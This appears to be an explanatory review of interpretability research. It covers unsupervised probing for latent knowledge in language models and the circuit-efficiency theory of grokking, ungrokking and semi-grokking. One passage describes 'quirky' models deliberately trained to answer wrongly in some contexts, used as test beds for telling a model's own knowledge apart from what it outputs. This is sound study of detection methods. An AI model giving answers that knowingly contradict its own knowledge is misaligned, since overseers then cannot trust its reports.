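Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. For each question, they averaged the activations of the "Yes" text and the "No" text. Averaging cancels most of the differences between the two texts, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as "Shed" at the end. They then clustered the questions by these averages, which should separate the "Shed" questions from the "Banana" questions.

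The last step is to normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. In the "Shed" cluster, every "Yes" text has the same combination of answer and last word, so subtracting the average removes that combination. Truth survives because some of those "Yes" texts are true and others are false. On film reviews with Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised average accuracy in all four cases, though by only one percentage point for PCA with Alice's opinion:

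| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

It barely changed the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues said that it does not separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they tried it on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of the answers.

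To separate a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge, researchers need a model that they can make answer wrongly on purpose. Farquhar and colleagues wanted more test beds for latent knowledge, and the "quirky" models developed by Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and others are one example. Researchers train a quirky model to answer wrongly in some contexts and correctly in others, then measure how much a probe's answers depend on the context.

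### Newer methods and less artificial distractors

Some later unsupervised methods do not use probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and related methods have performed as well as training on correct labels.

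Unsupervised methods still depend on which concepts are prominent in the model. In one test of internal coherence maximisation, the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model received no hint of this preference. The method failed, as its developers intended, because the model's idea of a good poem does not depend on whether it mentions the sun.

Canavan and colleagues tested a relative of this method that needs less compute, along with CCS, PCA and several others, on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used the version without instruction training, so their results do not show how much that training would help. In the mathematics problems, the professor's endorsement cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by no more than five points, and a different verb tense by no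 more than two. Canavan and colleagues suggested that the endorsement reduced accuracy the most because it was the most prominent of the three changes. However, they inferred its prominence from the drop in accuracy, so their hypothesis fits the results but they did not test it separately.

They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, where political leaning was already present as a distractor. A statement's truth was uncorrelated with whether it was left-wing or right-wing. When the question in the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than truth, as they should. When the question was about factual correctness, the answers still matched leaning better, except with methods that combined many PCA directions.

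Those combinations did not solve the problem in general. When the prompt asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit, the combinations' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as they matched the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. Only the method related to internal coherence maximisation avoided this, and it had failed on the political statements.

Using political statements addresses much of the complaint about artificial distractors, though a statement's leaning differs from a simulated person's belief about whether it is true. Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attributed some of the poor results on that task to features such as answer length, the kind of unnoticed pattern that Farquhar and colleagues had worried about.

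## How circuit efficiency explains grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the late jump from memorising to generalising. In their main example, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible problems. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. The network got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect.

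An explanation of grokking has to say why training still changes a network that has almost no errors left to correct. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network can still lower its loss by replacing one way of getting the right answers with a more efficient one.

### Two ways to get the training data right

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are 113 answers, and the right one has a logit of 10 while the others have 0. The network answers correctly, with a loss of about 0.005. Raising the logit to 15 leaves the answer the same but cuts the loss to about 0.00003. Training therefore keeps pushing logits up, usually by making the network's weights larger.

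Weight decay pushes in the opposite direction. It is a penalty that grows with the parameter norm, the overall size of the network's weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues applied this trade-off to each of the network's circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces a large logit for a small parameter norm, and they expect grokking under three conditions:

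- The network can fit the training data with a memorising circuit, which fails on new problems, or with a generalising circuit, which works on them.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

The network memorises first because that is quicker. Once the generalising circuit starts to grow, the network can produce the same logits with smaller weights by relying more on that circuit and less on memorisation. Test accuracy rises as this shift happens.

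Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already found such a generalising circuit in a transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. To score a candidate answer c to the problem a + b, it combines terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. All five cosines equal 1 when c is correct, and some are smaller when it is wrong. The same few waves therefore work for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas a memorising circuit has to store each answer.

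### A toy model

To check that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed circuits whose logits the network adds. On training problems, both circuits give the right answer a logit of 1. On test problems, the generalising circuit still does so, but the memorising circuit gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Training can change only how strongly each circuit counts, with strength g for the generalising circuit and m for the memorising one.

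At a strength of 1, the generalising circuit has a parameter norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. The model also needs a rule for how the norm grows with strength. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so making the logits g times larger requires parameters g^(1/κ) times larger. The simulation uses κ = 1.2. Squaring the norms, as weight decay does, gives

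penalty = g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3)

The prediction loss on the training data depends only on the total strength, g + m, so the best split of any given total is the one with the lowest penalty. At that split, a little extra strength adds the same penalty in either circuit, so g^(2/3) = 4m^(2/3), which gives g = 8m. The generalising circuit is therefore eight times as strong as the memorising one, though at equal strength its norm would be only half as large.

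This mixture depends on κ. The table gives the penalty for three ways of reaching a total logit of 9:

| Split | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generalising | 38.9 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 8 generalising, 1 memorising | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| All memorising | 155.8 | 36 | 17.3 |

The penalty grows as strength to the power 2/κ. When κ is below 2, this power is greater than 1, so each extra unit of strength adds more to the penalty than the last, and the penalty is lowest when the network keeps some of both circuits. When κ is 2 or more, extra units no longer add more than earlier ones, and the penalty is lowest when the network uses only the more efficient circuit. Filan compared the two cases to investing with diminishing or increasing returns.

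To make the generalising circuit slow to develop, the simulation treats each circuit's strength as the product of two numbers, each growing at a rate that depends on the size of the other. The first number starts at 0 for both circuits, while the second starts at 1 for memorising and 0.005 for generalising. The generalising circuit's first number therefore grows 200 times more slowly at the start. Multiplying it by the small second number makes the circuit's strength grow 40,000 times more slowly. With these settings, the simulation produced the familiar grokking curves, in which training loss fell early and test loss fell only after the generalising circuit began to grow noticeably, around step 2,500.

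When Varma and colleagues raised the generalising norm from 1 to 4, the generalising circuit never grew and test loss stayed high. When they instead let both circuits learn at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. This shows that the three conditions are sufficient in a model built to contain them, but not whether real networks meet them.

### The critical dataset size

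Generalising ends up more efficient because memorising tends to become less efficient as the dataset grows. Suppose a network has found the most efficient way to memorise 1,000 examples and a researcher adds one more. The memorising circuit will probably get the new example wrong, so it has to change. The change can't make it more efficient, because a more efficient circuit that fitted all 1,001 examples would also have been a better way to fit the first 1,000. The generalising circuit already gets the new example right, so its efficiency stays the same.

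Memorising a handful of examples should be more efficient than learning a general method. If generalising is more efficient on large datasets, the two must be equally efficient at some size in between, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. They expect grokking well above this size but not well below it.

In the toy model, a modest change in parameter norm greatly changes the balance between the circuits. If the generalising norm stays at 1 while the memorising norm rises from ½ to 2, the best ratio of generalising to memorising strength goes from 1:8 to 8:1. The strength of weight decay, α, does not affect this ratio because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. A stronger penalty should make the network switch from memorising to generalising sooner, but it should not change the critical dataset size.

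### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They measured the efficiency of memorising by training networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. For generalising, they used large datasets and kept only networks in which the circular method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. For a given logit, the parameter norm of the memorising networks rose with the dataset size, while that of the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, but the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones, as a crossover requires.

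The more surprising prediction was that a network should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 problems, then continued training on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining problems fell sharply to nearly zero, though the networks still got the subset right. The curves of accuracy against subset size were almost identical for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and for most of them weight decay did not change the threshold.

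Reviewers asked how ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new data. In ungrokking, the researchers only remove examples. The theory also predicts a sharp threshold that does not depend on weight decay, whereas ordinary forgetting might be gradual. Varma told Filan that the result counts against some other explanations of grokking. If a network groks because it has found the right representation of the numbers, or has reached the right circuit by a random walk, it is unclear why removing data should make it revert.

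According to the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size may settle on one of the circuits, or it may keep a mixture and reach only middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one of them reaching 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. The researchers suspected that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

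*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of circuit efficiency. Ungrokking is the stronger evidence because its absence would have counted against the theory, whereas the theory allowed for semi-grokking not to occur.

Varma first told Filan that the theory predicts the exact dataset size at which ungrokking begins. When Filan questioned this, Varma agreed that it predicts a sharp threshold but not where it lies. The task also has no single threshold. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

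### From the toy model to a real network

In the theory, the two circuits have separate parameters and interact only when the network adds their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic". A network's largest weights when it memorises and its largest weights after it generalises overlap far more than expected by chance. He thought the circuits might be closer to cannibalising each other than to growing and shrinking independently, but did not know in detail how this would work.

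There are also more than two circuits. Filan was surprised that efficiency varied so much between random seeds, because he thought there couldn't be many ways to add two numbers. Varma answered that even the circular method is a family of methods, which differ in the waves they use and how strongly they use them. Training doesn't always find the most efficient one. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues guessed that the network had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

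The paper doesn't explain why generalising circuits are slow to form. Varma's best guess, which came from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, is that they have several parts that are useless without one another, so training does little to strengthen each part until the others have developed. A network can memorise examples one at a time, however, and each one helps immediately. This doesn't explain how the generalising circuit starts to form at all, but Varma found it plausible that the random starting weights already contain a very weak version of it.

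Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, separately timed how long small transformers took to generalise on division problems and how long they took to memorise the same number of random answers. Smaller models generalised first and had no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data. Larger models memorised faster, and grokking began near, but not exactly at, the size where memorising became faster than generalising. This supports the claim that grokking needs a slower generalising circuit, but doesn't explain why that circuit is slower.

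The timing of the jump is another difficulty. Nanda and colleagues divided one training run into three phases. The network memorised the data in the first 1,400 passes, built the generalising circuit until about pass 9,400, and then removed what it had memorised. Test performance improved suddenly only in this last phase, which they call clean-up. Filan said he would have expected some improvement while the generalising circuit was forming.

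Varma replied that the network's answer depends on which logit is highest. While the memorising circuit still gives high logits to wrong answers on test problems, a weaker generalising circuit does not affect accuracy. In the toy model, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% the moment the generalising circuit became stronger. Real networks pass through intermediate values because the circuits are more confident on some problems than on others, so memorisation has to fade almost completely before every answer is right. Varma accepted that his theory mostly describes where training ends up, and much less how it gets there.

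### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious problem is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the division example that made grokking known. Varma and colleagues conceded that their explanation is therefore incomplete, but did not think it was wrong. They suggested that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may itself favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

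Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, proposed a different account. They found that once a network gets every training example right, its updates mostly scale up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Eventually the correct logit is so much larger than the others that rounding makes the loss exactly zero. The training signal for the correct answer then vanishes, and the network may stop learning before it generalises. This happens sooner on smaller datasets, which would help explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay when they trained on half of the problems, while Nanda and colleagues, who used 30%, did not.

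Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax, the usual function for turning logits into probabilities, with one less prone to rounding errors. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their parameter norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that points along the existing weights and mainly rescales the logits. The networks then generalised without a long delay, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On this view, weight decay helps because it stops the weights from growing in that direction.

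The rising norm shows that grokking doesn't require the network's weights to shrink, but because the logits were growing too, it doesn't show that generalising needs as large a norm as memorising to produce the same logits. The experiment that removed the delay is harder to fit into Varma's theory, because it suggests that the generalising circuit's slowness depends on how the network is updated as well as on the circuit itself. Prieto and colleagues' account doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, though, in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising.

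Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also argued against explanations based on weight decay. They trained a network on 20% of the problems for one modulus, using the outputs of a network that had already grokked a different modulus. The new network generalised without weight decay while its norm rose, and a network trained without this teacher failed to generalise. But the teacher supplies information that the examples don't, so this isn't a clean test of the critical dataset size. Singh and colleagues estimated that size at about 25% of the problems, based on at most 30,000 passes through the data. Varma's run with 1,532 examples, 12% of the problems, generalised fully after about 18 million passes.

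When training does include weight decay, later measurements fit the theory better. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found across 293 runs that the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, and that it grew with the logarithm of the ratio of the squared norm at memorisation to that after grokking. On one task where the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation, none of the 15 runs had a delay. These measurements cover the whole network's norm, so they don't directly test how much norm each circuit needs for a given logit.

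As a sharper test, Filan proposed finding a case of grokking that doesn't come from weight decay and continuing training on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. If some other form of efficiency causes the grokking, the network should still ungrok below some subset size. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary for every kind of efficiency.

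### Grokking outside arithmetic

*Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, in a slightly unusual set-up. It attributes the delay in generalising to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues thought this was compatible with their theory, since very large starting weights could slow generalisation. But *Omnigrok*'s explanation would not cover their own experiments, where they expected something else to slow it.

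*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to find the standard form of grokking in realistic settings had failed. Circuit efficiency offers a reason. Arithmetic modulo 113 has one cluster of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and another of efficient circuits that are learned slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and facts, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Varma and colleagues would therefore not expect one sudden jump.

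*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also questions what the jump in accuracy means in transformers that reason by combining facts. Grokked and non-grokked models used the same reasoning paths, and the grokked models had only limited success with new facts. In some models, accuracy jumped without a generalising circuit forming. The transformers reused the same parameters across layers, so these results may not apply to ordinary language models.
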